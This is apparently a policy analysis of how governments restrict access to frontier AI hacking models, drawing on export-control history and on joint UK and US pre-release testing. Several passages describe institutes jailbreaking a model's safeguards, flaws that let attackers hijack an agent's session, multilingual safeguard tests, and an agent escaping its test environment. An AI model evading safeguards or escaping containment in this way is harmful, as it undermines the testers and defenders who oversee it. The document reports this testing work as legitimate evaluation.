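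In November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and Australia, signed a declaration on AI supply chains. It covers the theft and smuggling of AI technology, attacks on infrastructure and economic coercion, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). It does not promise continued access to any model. A useful guarantee would name the organisations that keep access during a restriction, as the Commerce Department's list of approved American organisations did on 26 June. It would also set a minimum notice period.

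Many European politicians prefer a domestic model. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the shutdown proved "tech sovereignty was never abstract." The obstacle is the small size of European AI companies. In June, France's leading AI company, Mistral, was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. The French council wants European countries to pool computing power for frontier research and to recruit foreign developers who no longer feel welcome in the United States. Pooling makes sense because a medium-sized country could spend billions on its own and still have a model that finds fewer flaws than the one it lost access to.

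A country may have other good reasons to build a domestic model, such as industry, language or privacy, but building one is a slow way to improve network security. Defenders need something they can use during the next interruption, which may come long before a European frontier model does.

Open-weight models are the best short-term answer. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview on cyber tests. A national security team that already runs it can keep working if access to American models is shut off, with a tool a few months out of date. The team can use the model despite its Chinese origin, because it can run on machines with no internet connection. The team should check the model's suggested fixes especially carefully, because the developer could have trained a weakness into the model that testing misses. It should also keep its copies, because Chinese developers may publish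 models with weaker cyber skills in future.

The Australian government's advisory on frontier AI, which government bodies must follow, states that most agencies "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected." iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the advisory puts patching and secure settings first. That seems right for an agency that mainly uses other people's software, because its job is to install fixes that others have written.

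That argument is less convincing for teams that write their own programs. The Medicare flaw was in the portal's own code, so Australia could not wait for a foreign vendor to find it. In October, researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and several Australian government sites had to go offline for urgent repairs. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said in November that the government should be able to use the technology "to find vulnerabilities before others do." Only a few expert teams need strong models for that, rather than thousands of ordinary offices, so access is much easier to negotiate.

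### Duties for operators of essential services

A government has the most authority over the operators of its own hospitals, power networks and water supply. It can impose security duties on them without any foreign government's consent. These duties protect against an attacker with a jailbroken account, an attacker with stolen weights and an agent that has escaped its test environment, because all three have to get into the same systems.

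The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, has published a long list of recommended actions against AI-enabled attacks. An operator with little money could start with four things, in this order:

1. Install fixes quickly, beginning with systems that face the internet. The Directorate advises boards to accept short outages for this, and to list every internet-facing service daily. An inspector can pick a serious flaw from the past few months and ask when each affected system received the fix. The slowest system matters more than the average.
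2. Separate the networks, so that somebody who breaks into the public website can't reach the patient records or the pumps. To check this, hired testers start with control of the website and try to get further. The operator's security staff should not know the date, because the exercise also shows whether anyone reads the logs.
3. Prepare to work without the computers. Staff should run the service by hand for a whole shift, at a quiet time, and write down everything they could not do. Technicians should also restore the main system from a backup onto clean machines and record how long it takes.
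4. Arrange a second supplier for anything the service can't do without for long. The operator can test this by moving real work to the second supplier for a day. The test should take place with the first supplier's login service switched off, or it may miss a shared dependency.

Patching comes first because it is quick to start and closes the old weaknesses that most attackers use. Adding a second supplier comes last because it is expensive and does little against a break-in, though it may deserve a higher priority for a service that depends entirely on one foreign cloud provider.

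Fast patching is also risky, because an operator that installs every update automatically will install faulty ones too, as CrowdStrike's customers did in 2024. The Directorate recommends suppliers that send security fixes separately from new features, so that the automatic updates are small and well tested. An operator can also try each update on a few machines first, although this briefly delays the update for the rest.

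Someone other than the operator has to check whether it is ready for an attack, because a written plan is easy to produce and a questionnaire will mostly measure how many organisations have one. In a 2024 audit, two years before OpenAI's agent reached the portal, Australia's national audit office (ANAO) reported that 82% of the main government bodies said they had a plan for responding to cyber incidents, and 71% rated their own backups as meeting the second level of the government's standard. But when ANAO examined Services Australia closely, it found that the agency was not well placed to keep its services going or recover them after a serious attack, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

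Duties also cost money that many operators don't have. A large bank can pay for testers and a second supplier, while a rural water company may have one technician for all its IT. If the law only fines that company for slow patching, it will buy a consultant's report instead of patching faster. The government would get more protection by paying for shared staff to install fixes and test backups at many small operators, and by fining only companies that could afford the work and did not do it.

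## Getting other supplier countries to adopt the same restrictions

A government needs the cooperation of other supplier countries to keep attackers away from frontier models, because an attacker refused by a supplier in one country can try a supplier in another. It can take some domestic measures alone, such as ordering its hospitals to patch their software faster.

### One willing supplier is enough

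Suppose three suppliers offer equally good models, and each independently refuses an attacker 90% of the time. The probability that all three refuse is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so about 27% of attackers get a model even though each supplier refuses 90% of them. If one supplier doesn't restrict access at all, every attacker can get an equally good model from it, and the other two suppliers' refusals don't prevent anyone from getting one.

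The more suppliers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will agree to supply, even if all of them are careful. With five suppliers, all refuse in 59% of cases, and with ten, all refuse in only 35%.

The refusals are unlikely to be fully independent. A clumsy attacker who fails with one supplier will probably fail with the others, which raises the chance that all three refuse from 73% towards 90%. Suppliers can also raise this chance by telling each other whom they have refused. If a refusal by the first supplier raises the chance of refusal at the other two to 99%, all three refuse in 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 88% of cases. Suppliers could do this by exchanging account details, without a treaty, but an attacker who uses a different identity with each supplier would defeat it.

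Suppliers' models also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Suppose an attacker succeeds 60% of the time with supplier A's model, 50% with B's and 20% with C's, and tries them in that order. The table gives his average chance of success.

| Who restricts | C's model is weak (20%) | C's model has caught up with B's (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 60% |
| A and B refuse 90%; C refuses nobody | 27% | 51% |
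| All three refuse 90% | 12% | 15% |

While C is well behind, A and B can more than halve the attacker's chances without C's help. After C catches up, the same restriction by A and B achieves very little. C's participation then lowers the attacker's chances by 36 percentage points instead of 15. C's government can therefore demand more in return for it, so it makes sense to approach C early.

For an American official, the other supplier country, C, is mainly China. But the US may first need to extend the restrictions to other American suppliers, since the June 2026 order covered only Anthropic and left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale.

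### American encryption controls in the 1990s

Until 1996 American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, which made it hard for companies to export anything but weakened versions. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave foreigners a version with 40-bit keys and kept 128-bit keys for Americans. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in about eight days using spare computers. Many Americans ended up with the weak version too, because it was easier to download.

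Foreign companies sold strong encryption while the United States restricted its export. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong algorithms. The American government dropped most of its restrictions in January 2000, when it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review. Some software continued to support the weak export encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using it.

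Export lawyers call this problem foreign availability. It arises more slowly with AI than with encryption, because a competent programmer could write encryption software from published algorithms, while a frontier model is very expensive to train and few companies can build one. The delay ends once someone publishes the weights of an equivalent model.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, American officials must consider how far other countries have developed an emerging technology before they control it. They must also weigh how a control would affect American development and whether it would limit the technology's spread. Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025) applies this test and argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. The argument is strong against a rule that covers models that other countries can match, but it doesn't account for a closed model with a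 lead of several months in hacking, because Cremean wrote before any model could take over a simulated company network.

### The 2013 rule on intrusion software

A shared rule can also fail. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology to control. Each member writes the lists into its own law and decides on its own licences. In December 2013 the members added to the lists tools for making, delivering and controlling "intrusion software", meaning programs that defeat a computer's protections to take data or change how it runs. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

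The wording also covered technology for developing such software, and an engineer who reports a flaw to a foreign vendor often has to send a working exploit. The US Commerce Department published a draft of its own rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences just to discuss flaws with its own staff and with other companies. The department withdrew the draft, and American diplomats asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 the group exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

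Countries that adopted the rule sooner applied it differently from one another. In 2015 Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, a broad export licence, then withdrew it the following year, after leaked files had exposed the company's customers. Israel is not a member but follows the Wassenaar lists in its own law, and it still licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware abroad. In terms of the example above, these countries had the same rule but very different refusal rates.

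Governments that draft a common access rule for AI should ask the people who repair software to read it first, and include an exemption for them in the original text. Wassenaar's members took four years to add theirs, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time.

### Chip-making machines

The Netherlands, the United States and Japan have had more success controlling the machines that make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Netherlands has barred it from selling them to China since 2019. The United States restricted a wider range of its own equipment in October 2022. Japan followed in July 2023, and in September the Netherlands extended its restrictions to ASML's best machines of the older type, which use deep ultraviolet light.

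The two Dutch controls had different results. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) quotes a broker who says that Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. But they have plenty of the older machines, because they bought the ones they still could. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and its factories now have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Some of these make AI chips, but the chips are expensive because only about 40% of those on a wafer work, compared with the usual 80%.

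The control held where one country had the only supplier and blocked exports before any machine had shipped, but customers stocked up where restrictions came in stages. The controls also gave Chinese toolmakers a protected market. Their share of tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, though Beijing was already supporting them.

No AI company has a position like ASML's in chipmaking equipment. A comparable group of supplier countries for frontier models would have to include both the United States and China, but China was the target of the chip controls. However, a developer that runs its own servers has one advantage over a chip equipment maker, because it can withdraw a service it has already sold.

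### CoCom and the veto

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept sensitive goods from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work in Paris around 1950, operated without a treaty, and grew to 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a Soviet-bloc country had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block it.

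CoCom's veto kept even the most lenient government from quietly licensing what its partners had refused, but it did not stop a company from lying to its own government. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The export papers described the machines as a simpler model. CoCom learned of the sale in late 1985, about two years after the machines had arrived, from an employee of a trading company involved in it. Congress later barred both sellers from the American market for three years.

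CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Its successor, Wassenaar, has no veto, and Russia is a member.

CoCom lasted because its members agreed on the enemy and depended on American protection. Neither is true of the United States and China. Neither country would let the other veto its model releases. Even allies would be slow to rule on a model, and a better one might replace it within months. The United States and China do share some enemies, such as criminal gangs that would attack hospitals in either country. They seem most likely to agree to restrict use by these gangs, and least likely to agree to restrict use by their own spies.

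A veto could still be useful for a narrower purpose. If allies share the weights of a strong model for defence, each could have the right to stop the others from passing them on.

### What persuades a government to join

Governments have used four methods, usually together.

One way to persuade other supplier countries is to share the evidence behind a restriction. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment while an ASML machine was waiting to go to China, and the machine's export licence then lapsed. The US secretary of state had also lobbied the Dutch prime minister, so it is hard to say how much the assessment influenced the outcome. The order on Fable 5 came with no published evidence, which gave other governments little reason to copy it.

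Another way to get supplier countries to adopt the same restrictions is to offer members something that outsiders don't get. In 1985 the US Congress allowed the government to treat countries outside CoCom like members in export licensing if they adopted comparable controls. The equivalent for AI would be to give a member's vetted defenders early access to the strongest models. That is attractive to an importing country such as Australia, which could restrict resale and hosting on its own territory, but much less so to China, which builds its own models.

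The MATCH Act, a disputed bill before Congress, would use market pressure to press American allies to match US controls on chip-making equipment by a deadline. The Senate's version allows 150 days for talks and up to 90 more, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). If the talks failed and delay would do serious harm, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign companies' equipment, as well as repairs and software updates for machines already in China. In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence act, but it was not yet law.

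*Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach unacceptable between partners. The Netherlands has much to lose, because ASML expects about 20% of this year's sales to come from China. On 3 December, *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (IO+, 2026) reported that eight large European companies had joined forces to reduce Europe's dependence on both the United States and China. The MATCH Act can't be the only reason they did so, but pressure on an ally clearly gives it a motive to become harder to pressure. A milder approach worked in 2024, when the Dutch updated their own rules and took over the licensing of two types of ASML machine from Washington.

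The fourth method is to offer money or projects. The United States has tried this through Pax Silica, the AI supply chain partnership it launched in December 2025. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chips, and in August it offered up to $50 million for a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish that any of the $250 million had been spent. In the Philippines, the promised benefit is a 1,620-hectare technology hub. Students, Indigenous groups and environmentalists oppose it, and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. responded in November that there was no deal yet, according to Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026).

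| Method | Cost to the country that asks | How a partner's defection would show |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat assessment | Reveals what its agencies know, and perhaps how | The partner endorses the evidence but refuses no more customers than before |
| Model access for members | More accounts that an attacker could steal or borrow | Usage logs show outsiders working through a member's accounts |
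| Market pressure | Goodwill, and later the partner's custom | Companies design out American parts or sell through third countries |
| Side payments | Money, and higher demands from the next partner | The partner accepts the project and keeps postponing the rule |

With AI, governments can also measure defection directly. A joint team could apply for accounts with each supplier, posing as customers the rule excludes. If the team sends each supplier 50 applications, one that refuses 90% will approve about 5 and one that refuses 70% will approve about 15, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The suppliers would have to agree to these checks beforehand. CoCom had no similar test and had to rely on people in the trade to report violations.

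### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Some early reports left out one signatory. Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times, named eight partners of the United States and omitted Singapore.

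Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The signatories agree that sensitive technologies, including software and knowledge, need protection because their theft or misuse would give a hostile actor a serious advantage. They agree that the critical infrastructure AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, energy and communications networks, needs protection too. They also resolve to set up working groups and propose five, including one on AI security and resilience.

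The declaration does not commit signatories to refuse any customer access to any model. Securing a supply chain means keeping chips, minerals and data centres available to friendly countries and safe from theft. Those protections would not stop an attacker who jailbreaks a model through a paid account, since that involves neither stealing anything nor disrupting a port. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, points out that the declaration is also non-binding.

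The declaration could become a starting point for an access rule. Model weights fit the definition of sensitive technology quite well, and the signatories plan a joint list of technologies that need more protection, Mint reports. In San Francisco they also discussed what the working groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Officials can judge whether the declaration matters for network security by checking in May if the list includes the weights of models that are good at hacking.

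Even then the group would include the United States but not China, the other main supplier country. China's foreign ministry responded to the signing by criticising closed and exclusive groups, VOA reported, though the US and China have separately discussed sharing ways to test models. The other nine signatories matter more as hosts of data centres, makers of chips and chip equipment, and customers than as suppliers.

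It isn't clear whether anyone else has signed since. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign the following week. But on 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an attack on the pact in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still gave the signatories as the United States and nine others.

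The wider Pax Silica partnership is easier to join and has grown much faster. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reported that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the launch meeting without signing. Both have since joined, along with the European Union, Germany, Argentina, Kazakhstan and others, and The Standard puts the total at 26. Kazakhstan also belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July and which has 37 members. Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration. Members never promised to choose a side, so none of this breaks a commitment. But it suggests that many of them joined for the projects and a say in discussions, and that fewer would stay if membership meant turning customers away.

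### Acting alone or waiting for partners

The best argument for acting alone is that it is faster. The order on Fable 5 took effect on the day it arrived. Japan took nine months to follow the American chip-equipment rules of 2022, and the Netherlands took eleven, even though both were close allies with few companies to regulate. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading models, so by the time partners agreed to restrict a model, most attackers could probably download an equally capable one.

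A country that goes first can also set an example. It is hard to ask the Dutch to give up sales that American companies still make, so it probably helped that the United States restricted its own toolmakers first. But the example will persuade other countries only if the first country bears much of the burden. In June the burden also fell on foreign defenders, and at the G7 summit their governments asked for access to the models, not for help restricting them.

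Even a temporary lead is worth something. In the table of unequal suppliers, A and B do well alone as long as C is far behind. A supplier country should therefore act alone if its developer is clearly ahead on tests of hacking ability, defenders can use the delay to make repairs, and vetted defenders, including foreign ones, keep access under the restriction.

Waiting for other supplier countries is better if an equally good model is already available elsewhere, as with encryption. Restricting a model alone would then deprive defenders of a tool and developers of sales without hindering attackers. Officials can check within days whether such an alternative exists by running the same hard tests on the best foreign and open models. Waiting also makes sense for a permanent rule on a whole class of models, because the rule will outlast any one developer's lead and will work only if other suppliers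 adopt it. Countries can use the time to get the wording right, which the Wassenaar members did only after agreeing on their controls.

Long public negotiations give buyers time to stock up before restrictions begin, as Chinese buyers did with ASML machines. China's draft controls may likewise be prompting developers to publish model weights before the rules take effect. Partner countries should agree on the text in private if they can, and start enforcing it on the same day.

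A government can act alone while it seeks agreement from other supplier countries. It could restrict a single dangerous model immediately, for 120 days, and offer those countries the test results and a draft common rule in the first week. If no other supplier country has adopted the rule after 120 days and an equivalent model is on the market, the restriction should lapse.

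## What joint testing has done so far

A government is more likely to adopt another country's restriction if its own experts have helped to test the model. Britain and the United States have jointly tested unreleased models from American developers. A larger network of institutes has compared testing methods on models that anyone could already use. UK AISI has tested many models alone and told other governments what it found.

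Only testing a model before its release gives a government the chance to act before attackers can use it. The network's exercises are instead meant to show whether two institutes that test the same model will reach the same answer.

### Two British and American tests in 2024

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their new models before and after release. Within four months, it and its British counterpart had together tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

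Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results together. The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards, while the tests of o1 covered all of these except safeguards. The institutes also gave the same tasks to older models, such as GPT-4o, to see how much had changed.

The hacking tasks were mostly training puzzles in which the model has to break into a program and find a hidden piece of text. The American institute used 40 public puzzles. The British one used 47, some public and some its own, and gave separate results for those at "cybersecurity apprentice" level.

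| New model | American puzzles solved | British apprentice-level puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.5% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 29%) |
| o1 | 45% (best comparison model: 35%) | 36% (best comparison model: 46%) |

Both times, the institutes got different results on whether the new model was the best at hacking. Sonnet came second on the American puzzles and first on the British ones, while o1 did the reverse. Sonnet nearly tied for first on the American puzzles, solving 13 of 40 (32.5%) against the top model's 14 (35%). On the same puzzles, o1 had a more convincing lead. It solved four more than the best comparison model, including three cryptography puzzles that no other model had solved. But an official who had seen only the British figures would have thought o1 was a step backwards.

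The results on safeguards were much clearer. Both institutes tried publicly known jailbreaks on Sonnet and usually got past the version of the safeguards they were given. Anthropic had the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. Nothing published suggests that either joint test delayed a release or changed its terms. Releasing a model without either was easier to defend in 2024 than it would be now, because a model that solved a third of these puzzles posed little threat to a company network.

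The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and staff. The version of o1 they received had trouble using its tools and formatting its answers. The testers adapted their software to work around this, but a finished version might still have scored higher. The institutes published the Sonnet results four weeks after that model's release and the o1 results about two weeks after o1's release.

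In 2025 the two institutes worked with the same developers to find and repair weak safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes this work as voluntary and says the developers gave the British institute deep access to their systems. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day. Anthropic said one of the institutes' findings led it to redesign part of its safeguards.

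These accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in showing that the cooperation worked. Still, the repairs are the best documented effect that joint British and American work has had on a product. A developer can make such repairs without postponing a launch, which may be why both companies were willing to talk about them.

### The network's exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and has published three joint exercises.

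| Exercise | Who took part | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers about a supplied text, use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
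| July 2025 | The same nine | A mix of open and closed models | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking |

The first exercise was a pilot to show the institutes what could go wrong when they tested the same model in different places, and it had little to do with hacking.

The second exercise is relevant to network security because an attacker can choose the language of his request. If a model refuses harmful requests in English but often answers them in Kiswahili, a government can learn very little from its English refusal rate. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the aim as finding out whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages.

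The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Safeguards varied by language and type of harm.

Some of the variation came from how the institutes scored the answers. An AI model judged each answer, and people who spoke the language also reviewed them. The two did not always agree, and the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. The human reviewers also needed clearer instructions. If a model refuses to help with a fraud but then explains in general terms how such frauds work, one reviewer may count this as a refusal and another as help, so two countries could report different refusal rates for the same answers.

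Translation caused further differences. A literal translation can make a natural request sound odd, which may lead a model to refuse or misunderstand it. The institutes concluded that translators should adapt prompts to local culture and testers should check the AI judge's instructions before relying on its scores.

In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants chose tasks from public benchmarks and focused on how to run such tests rather than on which model did best. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because the result depends on how many steps the agent may take, which tools it has and how often it may try again. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt would score it at 20%, while one that allows five would score it at 67%, the chance of at least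 one success (1 − 0.8^5). Both figures are correct, but a minister comparing them may think that one institute has made a mistake.

None of these exercises could have affected a model's release, because the institutes tested models that were already available. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading closed models, helped to lead the pilot. It does not appear among the participants in the next two exercises, which included the network's most useful work on agents.

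The network does not seem to have published a fourth exercise in 2026. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported in April that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models when the institutes met in July. This guidance would help other institutes run comparable tests, but it is not a joint test.

### One institute tests, others learn

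Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said in April that many other countries wanted to learn from UK AISI's work after it had tested Claude Mythos Preview. Most importing countries cannot build a simulated company network or get an unreleased model to attack it, but they can read the results of an institute that has done both.

The tests on the "Zero Energy" range are the most recent example. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the institute's own cyber team as the author, with no foreign institute. But Help Net Security reports that the American security company SpecterOps helped build the range and that the British NCSC helped review its defences.

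OpenAI gave UK AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. OpenAI released the model about two weeks before the institute published its findings. UK AISI had expected the cyber range used in the test to challenge models for months, but its director, Henry de Zoete, said the models got past the defences as soon as the institute tested them.

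The results also show how quickly a shared finding goes out of date. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve the range, at a cost of $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half the time and money. A foreign security agency that had based its response plan on the older model would have expected to have almost three times as long to catch an intruder as it would with the newer one.

The British prime minister received the findings before publication, and on the same day the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks. OpenAI said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards on risky cyber work and required an extra security review for wider access. It did not say that UK AISI's results had led to either measure. The documented effect was therefore a warning to defenders, which came after customers had the model.

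A government that only receives findings has to trust the tester's choices. UK AISI disclosed the router mistake that had given the models an easier start, so readers can allow for it. A less open institute might not have disclosed it.

### The agreements behind the access

In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. With its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, it then had agreements with five American developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

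Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from elsewhere in the government can take part. The announcement doesn't give CAISI the power to stop a release. Some of the more than 40 evaluations took place after a model's release, so the total doesn't show how often the government saw a model before release.

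The companies have separate agreements with UK AISI, which are also voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. They credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the institute has over a hundred technical staff.

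The public isn't told which models UK AISI receives. In January a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google's Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Secrecy may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also means outsiders usually learn that AISI missed a model only if somebody leaks the fact or a committee asks about it.

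### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing on 1 September 2026. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model before its release, although comparable American organisations had. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the newspaper as saying this was the first time anyone had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

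ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that De Zoete wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also wrote that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which began two days after Mythos 5.1's. So the institute had not lost access to American models in general.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

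The evidence for these events varies a good deal.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 before release | Its director, in a letter to Parliament |
| No organisation outside the United States had it at release | Anthropic, as the director's letter recounts |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Its director and the Cabinet Office |
| Comparable American bodies had Mythos 5.1 early | The Financial Times |
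| The White House asked for American tests to come first | A senior official and another person, both unnamed, in Politico |
| UK officials feared a wider protectionist shift | Unnamed officials, in the Financial Times |
| Washington later reversed the request | The Telegraph |

The public evidence does not show whether the White House kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain, as the first and fifth rows together might suggest. Mint reports that Anthropic appeared to be following the request, but the company said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations. Anthropic might have chosen that limit itself after the June order, which had made foreign access to Mythos 5 a matter for negotiation with Washington. Both explanations could be right.

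Politico's account also describes a rule that American testers go first, which is milder than a ban. British testers could still see a model before its release if the Americans finished early enough. Suppose a developer finishes a model four weeks before launch. American tests lasting one week would leave Britain three weeks, but tests lasting four would leave it no time, even though nobody had refused it access. This may explain how UK AISI could test GPT-6 Astra while such a policy was supposedly in force.

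Letting the United States test first has a reasonable purpose, since a government that learns of a dangerous flaw first can start repairing its own systems. But many American and British systems use the same software, and a British tester might find a flaw the Americans missed. If the goal is to repair shared software quickly, testing at the same time makes more sense than testing in turn.

### How Britain regained its place

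The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed course on British testing. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* included no comment from the White House or the companies. In a speech the next day, Narayan said Britain had worked with the American government and the developers so that UK AISI could "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He mentioned talks at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York.

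By using the word "retain", he avoided saying that Britain had lost anything. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph, so it reflects the timing of the news coverage better than the length of the interruption. UK AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, and nobody has published the date of the White House request.

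Narayan named only one model that UK AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Google had announced Argon on 30 September and given it first to vetted cyber defenders. Google was also taking part in the American government's voluntary process for early access, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. So UK AISI was testing the model before it went on general sale, but after some outside users had it. An agreement that promises access "before release" should specify whether "release" means general sale or the first access by outside users.

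When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Neither government has published terms that would keep the same thing from happening with the next model.

The European Union had to wait longer for access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks and about three months after Anthropic introduced the model. ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

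### Shared methods, borrowed models

The technical side of this cooperation has held up well. UK AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers already use it, including some in the United States. Institutes that have the software can keep using it regardless of what the White House asks of OpenAI. The network's findings about translation and scoring would be just as hard to withdraw.

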